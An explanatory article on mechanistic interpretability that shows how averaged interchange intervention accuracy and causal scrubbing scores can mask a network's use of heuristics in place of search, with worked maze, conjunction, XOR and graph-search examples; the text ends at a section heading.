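# How averaged causal abstraction scores can hide a network's use of heuristics in place of search

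## What does it mean to say that a network runs a search algorithm, and how is the claim scored?

A neural network follows a procedure that no programmer wrote. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples, and those weights determine the procedure. For each input, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. Someone with access to the network can read every activation without knowing what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedure as an algorithm that a person can follow.

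Search is one such algorithm. It computes an answer by exploring possible steps or states and using what it finds to choose. A chess program that plays out the replies to each candidate move is searching. A heuristic is a rule that maps surface features of the input to an answer without exploring alternatives, such as "capture the queen whenever you can". Unlike search, a heuristic works only while those features correlate with the right answer.

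### A small path-finding problem

One example is a maze with a start, an exit and four rooms. Rooms A and C are in the upper row, and rooms B and D are in the lower row. One-way passages lead from the start to A and B. The middle passages run either straight, from A to C and from B to D, or crossed, from A to D and from B to C. Exactly one of C and D leads to the exit. The input is the list of passages, and the task is to name the first room on the path to the exit. There are four possible mazes.

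A search can work backwards, checking C and D for the room that opens onto the exit, then A and B for the room that leads to that room. A heuristic can instead find which row the exit opens from and pick the first room in that row, ignoring the middle passages. The heuristic is always right on straight mazes and always wrong on crossed ones.

Search and the row heuristic will therefore both score perfectly in a test that uses only straight mazes. Adding crossed mazes exposes the row heuristic, but a perfect score still does not establish that a network searches. It might have memorised the answers to all four possible mazes without exploring any of them. In larger problems, correct answers are even weaker evidence of search, because nobody can test every input or list every rival rule beforehand.

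*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audits 50 small networks on a visual task in which one handwritten digit points to another. The networks pass their information through a few binary units, so the researchers could run every admissible intervention and compare the results with the intended explanation's predictions. Accuracy on held-out images like those used in training could not show what information a network was using. The intervention tests showed that the intended explanation mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

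### Swapping activations between two inputs

The usual response is to intervene inside the network, which requires a high-level model and an alignment. The high-level model is the algorithm that the network supposedly implements, written as variables and the rules that link them. For the backward search, one intermediate variable, M, is enough. M is the room that opens onto the exit. One rule computes M from the list of passages, and another outputs whichever first room leads to M. The alignment maps each variable of the high-level model to a part of the network's activations. Suppose that it maps M to a group of neurons halfway through the network.

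An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input while setting some activations to the values they take on a source input. Suppose the base is a crossed maze in which C opens onto the exit, and the source is a straight maze in which D does. The correct first room is B in both mazes.

1. Run the high-level model on the source and record M, which is D.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but set M to D. The base passages are crossed, so the room that leads to D is A. The predicted output is A.
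3. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the neurons that stand for M.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those neurons with the recorded values, let the remaining layers compute, and read the output.

If the network outputs A, it agrees with the high-level model on this intervention. The result is informative because A isn't the correct answer to either maze. If the neurons merely held a finished answer, the swap would carry over the source's answer, B. The row heuristic also gives B when D is the room with the exit. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab uses an arithmetic example with the same structure, in which a network is hypothesized to add three numbers by first summing two of them. The base 1, 3, 5 gives 9 and the source 4, 5, 6 gives 15, but moving the source's partial sum, 4 + 5 = 9, into the base should give 9 + 5 = 14.

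Researchers could disturb the neurons in cruder ways, by adding noise or setting them to zero. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats an argument from earlier work that swapping is better because it gives each component only values that some real input would produce.

### From exact agreement to a score

In the strict sense, a high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network, under a given alignment, when every intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the model. One disagreement is enough to refute the claim. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, which sets out the general theory, observe that such an all-or-nothing relation is of limited practical use, and they define a graded version. It has three ingredients:

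- a similarity function, Sim, which compares the state of the network after an intervention, translated into high-level variables, with the state of the high-level model after the corresponding intervention;
- a probability distribution, P, over the interventions;
- a statistic, S, which turns all the similarity scores into one number.

Write N(i) for the state of the network under intervention i, τ for the translation into high-level variables, and H(ω(i)) for the state of the high-level model under the corresponding intervention. Then

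score = S of Sim( τ(N(i)), H(ω(i)) ), with i drawn from P.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the simplest special case. Sim is 1 if the two outputs match exactly and 0 if they do not, and S is the mean. With n possible inputs, one variable to swap and equal weight on every pair of a base b and a source s, the formula becomes

IIA = (1/n²) Σ match( N(b, s), H(b, s) ),

where N(b, s) and H(b, s) now stand for the outputs after the swap, match is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all n² ordered pairs. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means that the abstraction is exact for that variable. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy against the high-level model.

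The theory does not prescribe P or S. Geiger and colleagues describe the similarity function, the distribution and the statistic as "points of variation" to be chosen for each use, because safety might require an explanation to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input but much less faithful on others. A mean treats a failure on a critical input like any other failure, but other statistics do not. For example, the paper cites a 2019 proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern to take the maximum distance over all interventions, so that a single bad intervention determines the score.

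In practice, the dataset often sets the distribution implicitly. The 2022 paper that introduced IIA defines it as an average over every pair of inputs, but notes that there are usually so many pairs that researchers have to sample at random. More recent definitions start from the sample. *PLOT* (2026) defines IIA as the fraction of evaluated base and source pairs on which the outputs agree, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, defines it as the proportion of pairs in a dataset. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) similarly treats faithfulness as agreement over a distribution of interventions. These definitions are not mistaken, but they make an IIA of 95% depend on the collection of pairs as well as on the algorithm and the alignment. If most of the pairs are easy, the score mostly reflects agreement on easy pairs.

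Mueller and colleagues say that the source input, which they call the counterfactual input, largely defines the task. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and a language model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. If the source input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it can produce the right name.

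### A network with perfect answers and an IIA of 81.25%

The paper that introduced IIA, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, includes an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical conjunction: output True if both inputs are True, and False otherwise. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for each input, and combines them with "and". The network has two hidden units, which the alignment pairs with the two variables. With True coded as 1 and False as 0,

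first unit = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input,

second unit = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input,

and the network outputs True when the two units add up to more than 1. On (True, True) they add up to 1.05. On the other three inputs the total never exceeds 0.55. The network is right on all four.

Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and we swap the first unit. The high-level model takes True for the first variable from the source, keeps True for the second from the base, and outputs True. In the network, the first unit becomes 0.45 and the second stays at 0.5, so the total is 0.95 and the output is False. The outputs differ because the two small cross weights make each unit depend slightly on the other input, and the total exceeds 1 only when both of these contributions are present.

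Four bases, four sources and two units make 32 interventions. Six of them fail, which gives an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%. The failures are not scattered at random. All six fall among the eight interventions for which the high-level model outputs True, and the two successes in that group are swaps of (True, True) with itself, which change nothing. The score therefore moves a great deal with the distribution, although the network, the algorithm and the alignment stay fixed:

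| Interventions that count | Agreements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 26 | 81.25% |
| The 24 with different base and source | 18 | 75% |
| The 8 for which the model predicts a change from the base's own answer | 4 | 50% |
| The 8 for which the model predicts True | 2 | 25% |

A network that always outputs False would score 75% on the first row, because conjunction predicts False in 24 of the 32 cases. The score also depends on how successes are counted. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) calls IIA a useful global summary that does not reveal where in the input space the failures lie. The paper counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable. The conjunction network passes on 10 of 16 pairs (62.5%) by that rule, and it would fail under a worst-case statistic.

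These failures matter even though no input ever puts the two units at 0.45 and 0.5 together. In the high-level model, the first unit stands for the first input and nothing else. If that were true, we could move the unit's value from one run to another without causing failures, and here we can't. A low IIA does not necessarily mean that a network will give wrong answers on actual inputs, however, since this network gives none.

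Geiger and colleagues then repair the network with interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs after a swap match the high-level model's. One update raises the IIA to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

### Learning the alignment

A low score can also mean that the researcher tested the wrong alignment. Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so that no group of neurons corresponds to it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues presented in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the alignment by gradient descent. It rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps a few of them between base and source, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to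 the high-level model's prediction. Training changes only the rotation, not the network or the high-level model. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while the best brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

The drawback is that the method now optimises the same quantity that serves as evidence, which can inflate the score. The 2023 paper includes a check for this, which applies DAS to untrained networks with random weights that perform at chance on the equality task. The IIA did not rise in small networks. It did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer has so many directions that some of them happen to steer the output. Researchers also have a reason to use more flexible alignments, since *Findings of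 the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from entries with non-linear components.

Even a perfect score can overstate what the network has computed at the chosen site. In the same 2023 paper, a fine-tuned language model, BERT, reached 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split that representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Those identities determine the entailment judgement, so swapping them had the same effect as swapping the judgement itself. Likewise, in the maze, neurons that merely store the list of exits would pass every test for M, even though the network had not yet worked anything out from the list.

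### Circuits and their faithfulness

Much of the literature makes a different sort of claim, about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour, and the standard measure of its quality is faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues say researchers often define ad hoc. Their own formula is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty)),

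where m measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer for the original input over the correct answer for the counterfactual input, and "empty" is the network with every component disabled. An f of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's preference. Both measures are cases of the graded scheme above, with different interventions and different similarity functions. In an IIA test, the researcher swaps the part that supposedly carries a variable and expects the output to change in a particular way. In a circuit test, the researcher disables or swaps everything outside the circuit and expects the output to stay roughly the same. A circuit with an f of 1 therefore locates the components that matter for the behaviour, but they could be running a search or looking up a table.

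## How can the average be high when search runs on only some inputs?

A network can use different procedures on different inputs. A path-finding network might search when the route is unclear but, on simpler mazes, just pick the first room in the exit's row. This is called heuristic fallback, where a network uses a heuristic on some inputs although it runs search on others. A set of inputs on which the network uses the same mechanism is a regime, and an averaged IIA combines the regimes into one number. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask what to make of an alignment for which 70% of interchange interventions succeed. The analysis might be mostly right, or the high-level model might be a completely misleading description of the network, and the same doubt applies at 95%.

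### Splitting the average

Suppose that researchers sort the test inputs into difficulty strata, groups of similar difficulty that they fix before they examine the network. Suppose also that they always take the base and the source from the same stratum. Let w_k be the share of all interventions that fall in stratum k, and let A_k be the IIA within that stratum. Then

IIA = Σ w_k A_k.

If easy inputs supply 90% of the interventions, a perfect score on those inputs makes the average at least 90%, whatever the network does on the hard ones.

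The weights are only part of the problem, because many interventions could not tell search from a heuristic in the first place. A discriminating intervention is an interchange intervention for which search and the rival heuristic predict different outputs. Let d_k be the share of discriminating interventions in stratum k, t_k the network's rate of agreement with search on them, and s_k its rate of agreement on the rest. Then

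A_k = (1 − d_k) s_k + d_k t_k.

In the cleanest case, a network that searches throughout a stratum has s_k = t_k = 1, and a network that uses the rival heuristic throughout has s_k = 1 and t_k = 0. The average then becomes

IIA = 1 − Σ w_k d_k, with the sum running only over the strata where the network uses the heuristic.

So replacing search with the heuristic throughout stratum k lowers the average by only w_k d_k. This drop is small if the stratum is rare or if the two mechanisms usually agree there. Researchers can rule out the heuristic as the mechanism for all of stratum k only if the average exceeds 1 − w_k d_k. This holds even for networks that depart from the clean case, because other failures can only lower the average further.

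The maze from the previous section is an extreme case. Its variable M is the room that opens onto the exit, and the row heuristic can use the same variable, since it turns M into the first room in M's row. When the base is a straight maze, search and the row heuristic turn every value of M into the same first room, so d is 0. When the base is crossed, they always disagree, so d is 1. A network that applies the row heuristic to straight mazes and searches only the crossed ones would solve every maze and score an IIA of 100% for M, whatever the mix of mazes. To detect the heuristic, researchers would need to test a second variable, for the layout of the middle passages. Swapping a crossed layout into a straight maze would change the answer if the network were searching, but not if it had already selected the row heuristic.

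Overlapping predictions also inflate scores in trained networks. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to judge whether "(o1 and o2) or o3" is true, where each of the three facts is true half the time. The researchers started with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a certain site in layer 7 holds the finished answer, and it received an IIA of about 0.78. Further tests showed that the site holds only o3. The hypothesis still scores well because "o1 and o2" is false on three quarters of the inputs, and on those the answer equals o3.

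If the site carries just o3, a swap gives the wrong result only when o3 is false in the source and the two inputs differ on whether "o1 and o2" holds. The chance of this is 0.5 × (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 19%, so IIA would be about 81%, close to the reported figure. All of these failures come from pairs with one input of each kind, which fits the paper's finding that IIA is high within each kind and low across them.

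### Four networks with similar averages

In an invented example, easy inputs make up 90% of the test set and hard inputs 10%. Researchers pair easy inputs with easy ones and hard with hard, so 90% of the pairs are easy and 10% are hard. On easy inputs, 5% of the interventions are discriminating. The figure is above zero because a swap mixes two inputs, which can create a harder problem than either one. On hard inputs, 50% are discriminating. The heuristic still agrees with search on the other half, as a poor rule often would if there were only two steps to choose from.

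Each of the four networks tested follows either search or the rival heuristic exactly, depending only on the stratum. For example, the network that searches only on hard inputs averages 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 100% = 95.5%.

| Network | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average | Discriminating, easy | Discriminating, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Search on hard inputs only | 95% | 100% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
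| Search on easy inputs only | 100% | 50% | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |
| No search | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |

A network that never searches has an average score of 90.5%. The two networks that search on only some inputs behave in opposite ways, but their averages differ by half a percentage point. With 1,000 sampled interventions, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 0.7 percentage points, so an experiment of that size could not reliably distinguish the two.

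Reporting scores for easy and hard inputs separately exposes the network that searches only on easy inputs, because it scores 50% on hard ones. That network is the more worrying of the two for anyone who wants to know what a network does when a problem requires search. Separate scores do much less to expose the network that searches only on hard inputs. It scores 95% on easy inputs and 100% on hard ones, and a researcher could easily attribute the missing 5% to a slightly imperfect alignment.

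The discriminating interventions distinguish this network from one that searches everywhere but whose swaps fail at random 5% of the time. Both would score 95% on easy inputs. But on the discriminating interventions for those inputs, this network never agrees with search, while the other would agree about 95% of the time.

The discriminating interventions from the two strata should not be pooled. They make up 4.5% of all interventions on the easy side and 5% on the hard side, so the pooled score would be 53% for the network that searches only on hard inputs and 47% for the one that searches only on easy inputs. These scores would again hide that each network switches mechanism completely. The samples are also small, since 1,000 interventions include only about 45 discriminating ones on the easy side and about 50 on the hard side. Researchers can get more by first computing both predictions,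 which does not require running the network, and then sampling more of the pairs on which the predictions differ.

Real results would be less clean than the zeros in the table. A discriminating intervention distinguishes search from a particular rival heuristic, so a network that uses a different heuristic might agree with search on some of these interventions by accident. A rate well below 100% is still evidence against search, but it does not identify the rule the network is using instead.

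### When the swap should change nothing

The simplest alternative to any claim that neurons represent a variable is that those neurons do nothing. Swapping inert neurons doesn't change the network's output, so if the high-level model also predicts no change, the intervention counts as a success. If the network answers correctly, inert neurons therefore score exactly the share of interventions for which the high-level model predicts no change.

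That share can be large. In the conjunction example from the previous section, the high-level model predicts a change in only 8 of the 32 interventions. If a network computed conjunction correctly in some other way, and the two variables were aligned with two idle units, it would score 75%. The actual network, whose units play nearly all of the role that the alignment assigns to them, scores 81.25%. In the maze example, if all four mazes are equally common, the base and the source have the same exit room half the time, so idle neurons aligned with M would score 50%.

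Easy inputs raise the average further when the best answer doesn't depend on what a search would find. Suppose a chess position offers a free queen, and no reply by the opponent makes taking it a mistake. A high-level model with a variable for the opponent's best reply will predict the capture for nearly every value of that variable. Neurons that play no part in the choice of move will therefore pass nearly every test on such positions.

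Geiger, Lu and colleagues noticed this early. Their *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studies a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They call a pair of examples "impactful" if the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output, and they map success across the network's layers using only impactful pairs. When they look for the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds, they require only one impactful pair in the set, which is a much weaker safeguard. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs whose predicted output differs from the original, and measures how often the network's answer flips to the predicted label.

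An impactful intervention tests the claim that the neurons are idle, but it may not distinguish search from a heuristic. For example, if the value D is swapped into a straight maze whose exit opens from C, search and the row heuristic both predict that the answer changes from A to B, so this impactful swap can't distinguish them. An intervention that search predicts will have no impact can still distinguish the two. If the base is a crossed maze and the source has the same exit room, search predicts no change, while the row heuristic predicts the other first room. A filter that keeps only impactful pairs would discard this intervention.

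### Hard inputs are rarer still in random pairs

The four-network example kept easy and hard inputs apart. The standard definition of IIA, which averages over all pairs, does not. If a share h of the inputs is hard, the share of pairs with a hard base and a hard source is h². With 10% hard inputs, the pairs divide as follows:

- 81% have two easy inputs;
- 18% have one easy and one hard input;
- 1% have two hard inputs.

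If 10% of inputs are hard, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about ten pairs in which both inputs are hard. If half of those were discriminating, about five could distinguish search from the heuristic. If only 1% of inputs are hard, one pair in 10,000 has two hard inputs, so the sample would most likely contain none. Such cases are even rarer when an intervention changes several variables. In the 2023 paper on distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues define IIA for k variables with a separate source input for each one. If h is the share of inputs that are hard, the share of interventions made up entirely of hard inputs is therefore h to the power k + 1. For two variables and 10% hard inputs, it is 0.1%.

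The mixed pairs cannot replace pairs of hard inputs, because their results are hard to interpret. Suppose a network searches only on hard inputs. On an easy source input, it never computes the search variable, so the aligned neurons may hold something unrelated. Moving their values into a run on a hard base input will probably cause a failure, even though the network does search on that input without the intervention. A network that never searches could fail on the same pair for a different reason. Only pairs of hard inputs test whether the variable carries over between two runs that are both supposed to involve search.

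If researchers rely on those pairs, the threshold from the decomposition becomes very high. With a weight of 1% and half of the pairs discriminating, using the heuristic on every one of them lowers the average by half a percentage point, so the average would have to exceed 99.5% to rule this out.

Testing more pairs reduces sampling noise but does not change how much each type of pair counts toward the average. Geiger, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples and ran all one million ordered pairs for each candidate location. If 100 of those examples had been hard, 10,000 pairs would have had two hard inputs. That is plenty for a separate score, but it is only 1% of the pairs being averaged, and all 10,000 would reuse the same 100 examples. Drawing pairs within strata and reporting each stratum separately avoids the dilution.

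Dilution can also hide where an account succeeds. *Bucketing the Good Apples* tests whether a Gemma language model, asked about one of ten groups of items in its prompt, finds the group by its position. This positional account works well for the first three groups and the last. If all ten positions were equally common, those four would make up 40% of inputs, but both inputs would come from them in only 16% of pairs. In the experiment, 24% of pairs passed in both directions. On its own, that figure would suggest that the positional account is mostly wrong at every position.

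### Errors that cancel in a mean loss

Averages can also fail in a way unrelated to rare inputs. Causal scrubbing, a method associated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation by making all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is right. If an activation is supposed to matter only through a certain feature, the method replaces it with one from another input with that feature. Replacements for activations that supposedly don't matter can come from any input. The usual test then compares the network's average loss, its average error on the task, before and after the replacements. If the explanation is right, the average should stay the same.

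The average can also stay the same when the explanation is wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 study, shows this on small hand-built computations whose true workings are known. One example uses two-bit inputs, all equally common, and the task is XOR, which outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit. It is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, so its mean absolute error is 0.5. The false explanation is that the model returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random. The model now outputs a random bit, which gives an expected error of 0.5 on every input. The expected error has risen by 0.5 on two inputs and fallen by 0.5 on the other two, so the mean is still 0.5.

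In that example the model was no better than random guessing, so the study adds one in which the model is clearly better. The task is to sum a list of digits whose last element is either 1 or −1, and the model returns the correct sum plus 2. Its error is always 2. The false explanation claims that the last element is irrelevant, so scrubbing draws that element again at random:

- in a quarter of cases 1 becomes −1, which lowers the output by 2 and removes the error;
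- in a quarter of cases −1 becomes 1, which raises the error to 4;
- in the other half the element keeps its value, and the error stays at 2.

The mean is again 2. The measured losses show how little the test detects:

| Task | Original model | Random labels | After scrubbing with the false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Sum with offset | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The study attributes the extra 0.01 in the XOR row to sampling noise.

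IIA avoids this kind of cancellation because it scores each intervention separately before taking the mean. Each success counts for at most 1, so it can't make up for a failure, and an IIA of 100% means that every intervention tested matched. In both of the study's examples, comparing the outputs run by run before and after scrubbing would show a change in half of the runs. The danger with IIA is dilution, where failures lower the score by too little to be noticed. The circuit faithfulness ratio from the previous section is more exposed to cancellation. If researchers average the preference for the correct answer over inputs before taking the ratio, a circuit can overshoot on some inputs, fall short on others, and still get a ratio of 1.

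Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes. If the original loss is zero on every input, replacements can only raise it, and the mean stays at zero only if every individual loss does. The study therefore warns against applying the method to models that generalise poorly and recommends looking at individual samples. Restricting a test to inputs that the network answers correctly, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did, prevents most cancellation. It doesn't reduce dilution, because a network with a good heuristic answers the easy inputs correctly, so those inputs stay in the test.

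In the discussion attached to the study, one commenter argues that the mean is sometimes the right target, because the thing to be explained may itself be an average, such as a model's good performance on a validation set. A heuristic that fires on part of the data without affecting average performance would then be a kind of noise, and an explanation need not capture it. Another commenter replies that such a heuristic could be crucial on other data, and that if destroying a mechanism changes the outputs, the network was using it. The first commenter's position is reasonable if the explanation claims only that a certain mechanism accounts for a low average loss. It cannot support the claim that the network runs search, because an explanation judged by the mean may leave out the heuristics the network falls back on. The discussion also considers scoring an explanation by the worst set of replacements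 it allows, instead of by the mean. This would have caught both false explanations, although the study's side of the discussion concedes that a maximum gives less information about how wrong an explanation is.

### Inputs on which a wrong variable passes every test

Researchers could detect all of the failures so far by looking at the right interventions, but some test sets contain no such interventions. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the method cannot distinguish two procedures with the same inputs and outputs when the explanation treats the procedure as a single step. A step labelled "sort the list" passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. Breaking the explanation into smaller steps helps, because the intermediate results then differ. But a narrow test set can make very different procedures equivalent, because they only need to give the same outputs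 on the inputs it contains.

A post titled *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* reduces the problem to a few binary variables. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable copies X1, and the output copies the intermediate variable, so X2 has no effect on the output. The only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal. The proposed high-level model is a chain in which an input determines an intermediate variable, which determines the output. Its alignment maps the intermediate variable and the output correctly, but maps the chain's input to X2 instead of X1.

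This explanation passes even though it is wrong about what causes the output. With no intervention, the chain predicts the correct output for both permitted inputs. If the intermediate variable is set to 1 while the input is (0, 0), the chain correctly predicts that the model outputs 1. Its predictions are also correct for the other settings. The error appears only on an input outside the permitted set, such as (1, 0), where the chain predicts 0 and the model outputs 1. In the decomposition, d is zero over the whole permitted set, so no choice of weights or strata within that set can reveal the error.

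One commenter on the post accepts the example but finds it unsurprising, because causal models always depend on assumptions about their inputs. The commenter notes that for any model and any valid abstraction of it, one can construct another model that behaves identically on the first n inputs and differently on the next one. The post's author agrees but says this misses the main point, which is that the explanation is wrong about the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs. The wrong prediction for (1, 0) is only evidence of that error.

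Another reply is that an explanation should be allowed to cover a limited range of inputs if it states the range, in this case "X1 equals X2", because networks do learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs. The author answers that the condition makes the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Stating the condition is enough for predicting outputs on those inputs, but not for finding out whether a network searches, because a heuristic could match search on all of them and differ from it only outside the range.

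The theory of causal abstraction does not remove the difficulty. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which requires the abstraction to hold only for internal states built from values that actual inputs produce. The reason it gives is practical, that researchers may be unable to check anything more. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that questions about which algorithm a system implements are best studied together with questions about generalisation and prediction. This view suggests why an explanation that covers only (0, 0) and (1, 1) looks so poor, though the paper does not address the puzzle directly.

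They also discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it makes a mistake. They say that, strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, but the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation if the larger system treats the exception as an error. This reasoning doesn't apply when a network falls back on a heuristic, because a heuristic that gives the right answer on easy inputs produces no error to correct.

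In the puzzle, changing X2 alone would expose the wrong variable, but it produces a forbidden input. In a neural network, separate groups of neurons may represent the two quantities even if those quantities are equal on every test input. Researchers can then change one quantity without the other by swapping neurons, which creates an internal state that no permitted input produces. If an alignment assigns the search variable to neurons that merely correlate with it, swapping those neurons will leave the output unchanged where search would change it. But if the alignment covers both groups, every swap changes the two quantities together, and only new inputs on which they differ can separate them, as a crossed maze separates the row heuristic from search.

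## How rare are the inputs that require search, and what do networks do on them?

The shares of hard inputs in the previous section were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for path-finding. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025, first released in December 2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs of known difficulty and checked, one input at a time, whether the networks were searching. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes its input as a sequence of units called tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information from some positions in the sequence to others.

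### How far ahead a search has to go

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. In these experiments the edges are one-way and never form a loop. The network receives the edges in random order, together with a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. It must do this in a single pass, without writing down intermediate steps. The task resembles the four-room maze, but with up to 41 vertices. It also covers simple proofs, because if each edge stands for "if X, then Y", a path from the start to the goal is a proof of the goal.

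The researchers measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps that a search must cover before it can tell the correct next step from the wrong ones. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let the S_i be the other paths that leave the start and share no further vertex with P. If |P| is the number of edges in P, the lookahead is

L = min( |P|, max |S_i| ).

In the study's example, the edges are 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. P is 8→3→6, which has two edges. The only rival path, 8→4→1, also has two, so L = min(2, 2) = 2. After one step, a search has reached 3 and 4. Neither is the goal and both lead further, so the search can't choose between them yet. The second step reaches 6 from 3.

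The formula takes a minimum because a search can succeed either by reaching the goal or by eliminating the alternatives. A long path is therefore not necessarily a hard one. Without the edge 4→1, for example, vertex 4 would be a dead end and L would fall to 1. The rule "avoid dead ends" would then give the correct answer, 3, without using the goal, even if the goal were ten steps beyond 3.

### Random graphs are almost always easy

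Saparov and colleagues first generated graphs by adapting a standard method for making random graphs. They put the vertices in a row and drew edges into each vertex from vertices to its left, usually one edge and never more than four. They then picked the start and the goal at random and discarded the graph if no path connected the two. They called this the naive distribution.

Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A large lookahead requires two long, separate paths out of the start, which random edges seldom produce. Describing a histogram of 10 million graphs with 41 vertices, the paper's preprint calls lookaheads above 6 possible but "astronomically unlikely". The recipe already favours sparse graphs, because dense ones tend to have even smaller lookaheads. The weights w_k in the previous section's decomposition are therefore practically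 zero for every stratum above 6.

The balanced distribution corrects this through the way its graphs are built. For a chosen L, the researchers draw a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then add one or more wrong branches from the start, each L or L + 1 edges long. These paths alone would still permit shortcuts, because the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge and every other vertex would have exactly one. The researchers add a chain that leads into the start, and further vertices with varying numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. Training uses every lookahead equally often. With 41 vertices, the maximum lookahead is 20, because two separate branches of 20 edges take up 40 vertices besides the start.

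In a third set of graphs, the star distribution, the start is at the centre of several chains of equal length and the goal is at the end of one.

### Accuracy by lookahead

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples from each distribution, and a fourth on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. They tested all four on new graphs. Except in the first two rows, the test graphs in this table are balanced ones with the stated lookahead:

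| Test graphs | Trained on naive | Trained on star | Trained on balanced | Trained on balanced, L ≤ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 65% | 99% | 99% |
| Star | 81% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| L = 1 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| L = 4 | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| L = 5 | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L = 12 | 40% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| L = 14 | 51% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| L = 16 | 50% | 99% | 99% | 67% |
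| L = 20 | 49% | 100% | 97% | 49% |

The network trained on naive graphs scores 99% on new graphs of the same kind, but its accuracy drops sharply between lookaheads 4 and 5. Saparov and colleagues attribute the drop to the scarcity of graphs with larger lookaheads in its training data.

Beyond that point, the network's scores are close to what choosing a branch at random would give. At lookahead 5, a graph with 41 vertices can hold between two and eight full-length branches. If these numbers are equally common, a random choice is right about 25% of the time. The same rough calculation gives 42% at lookahead 12 and 50% at lookahead 20, where the network scores 40% and 49%. The network appears to output any vertex that the start leads to. This barely affects an average over naive graphs, and it would barely affect an averaged IIA.

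The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 generalises to 13 and 14, but its accuracy then falls to 84% at lookahead 15 and 53% at 17, where it is again close to choosing at random between two branches. A test set that stopped at lookahead 14 would not show this decline.

The network trained on stars fails differently. It scores at least 92% on balanced graphs of every lookahead, but only 65% on naive graphs, most of which have lookaheads of 1 or 2. Lookahead alone therefore does not determine whether a network will succeed. Two graphs in the same stratum can differ in other ways that affect performance, which is one reason to consider other difficulty measures too. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), a later paper on related tasks, also identifies the graph's shape as critical to generalisation in these experiments.

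Even balanced data did not help once the graphs grew large enough. With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased. Larger networks and networks that could write out intermediate steps had the same difficulty. The largest network had only about 60 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would behave differently.

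### Checking for search one input at a time

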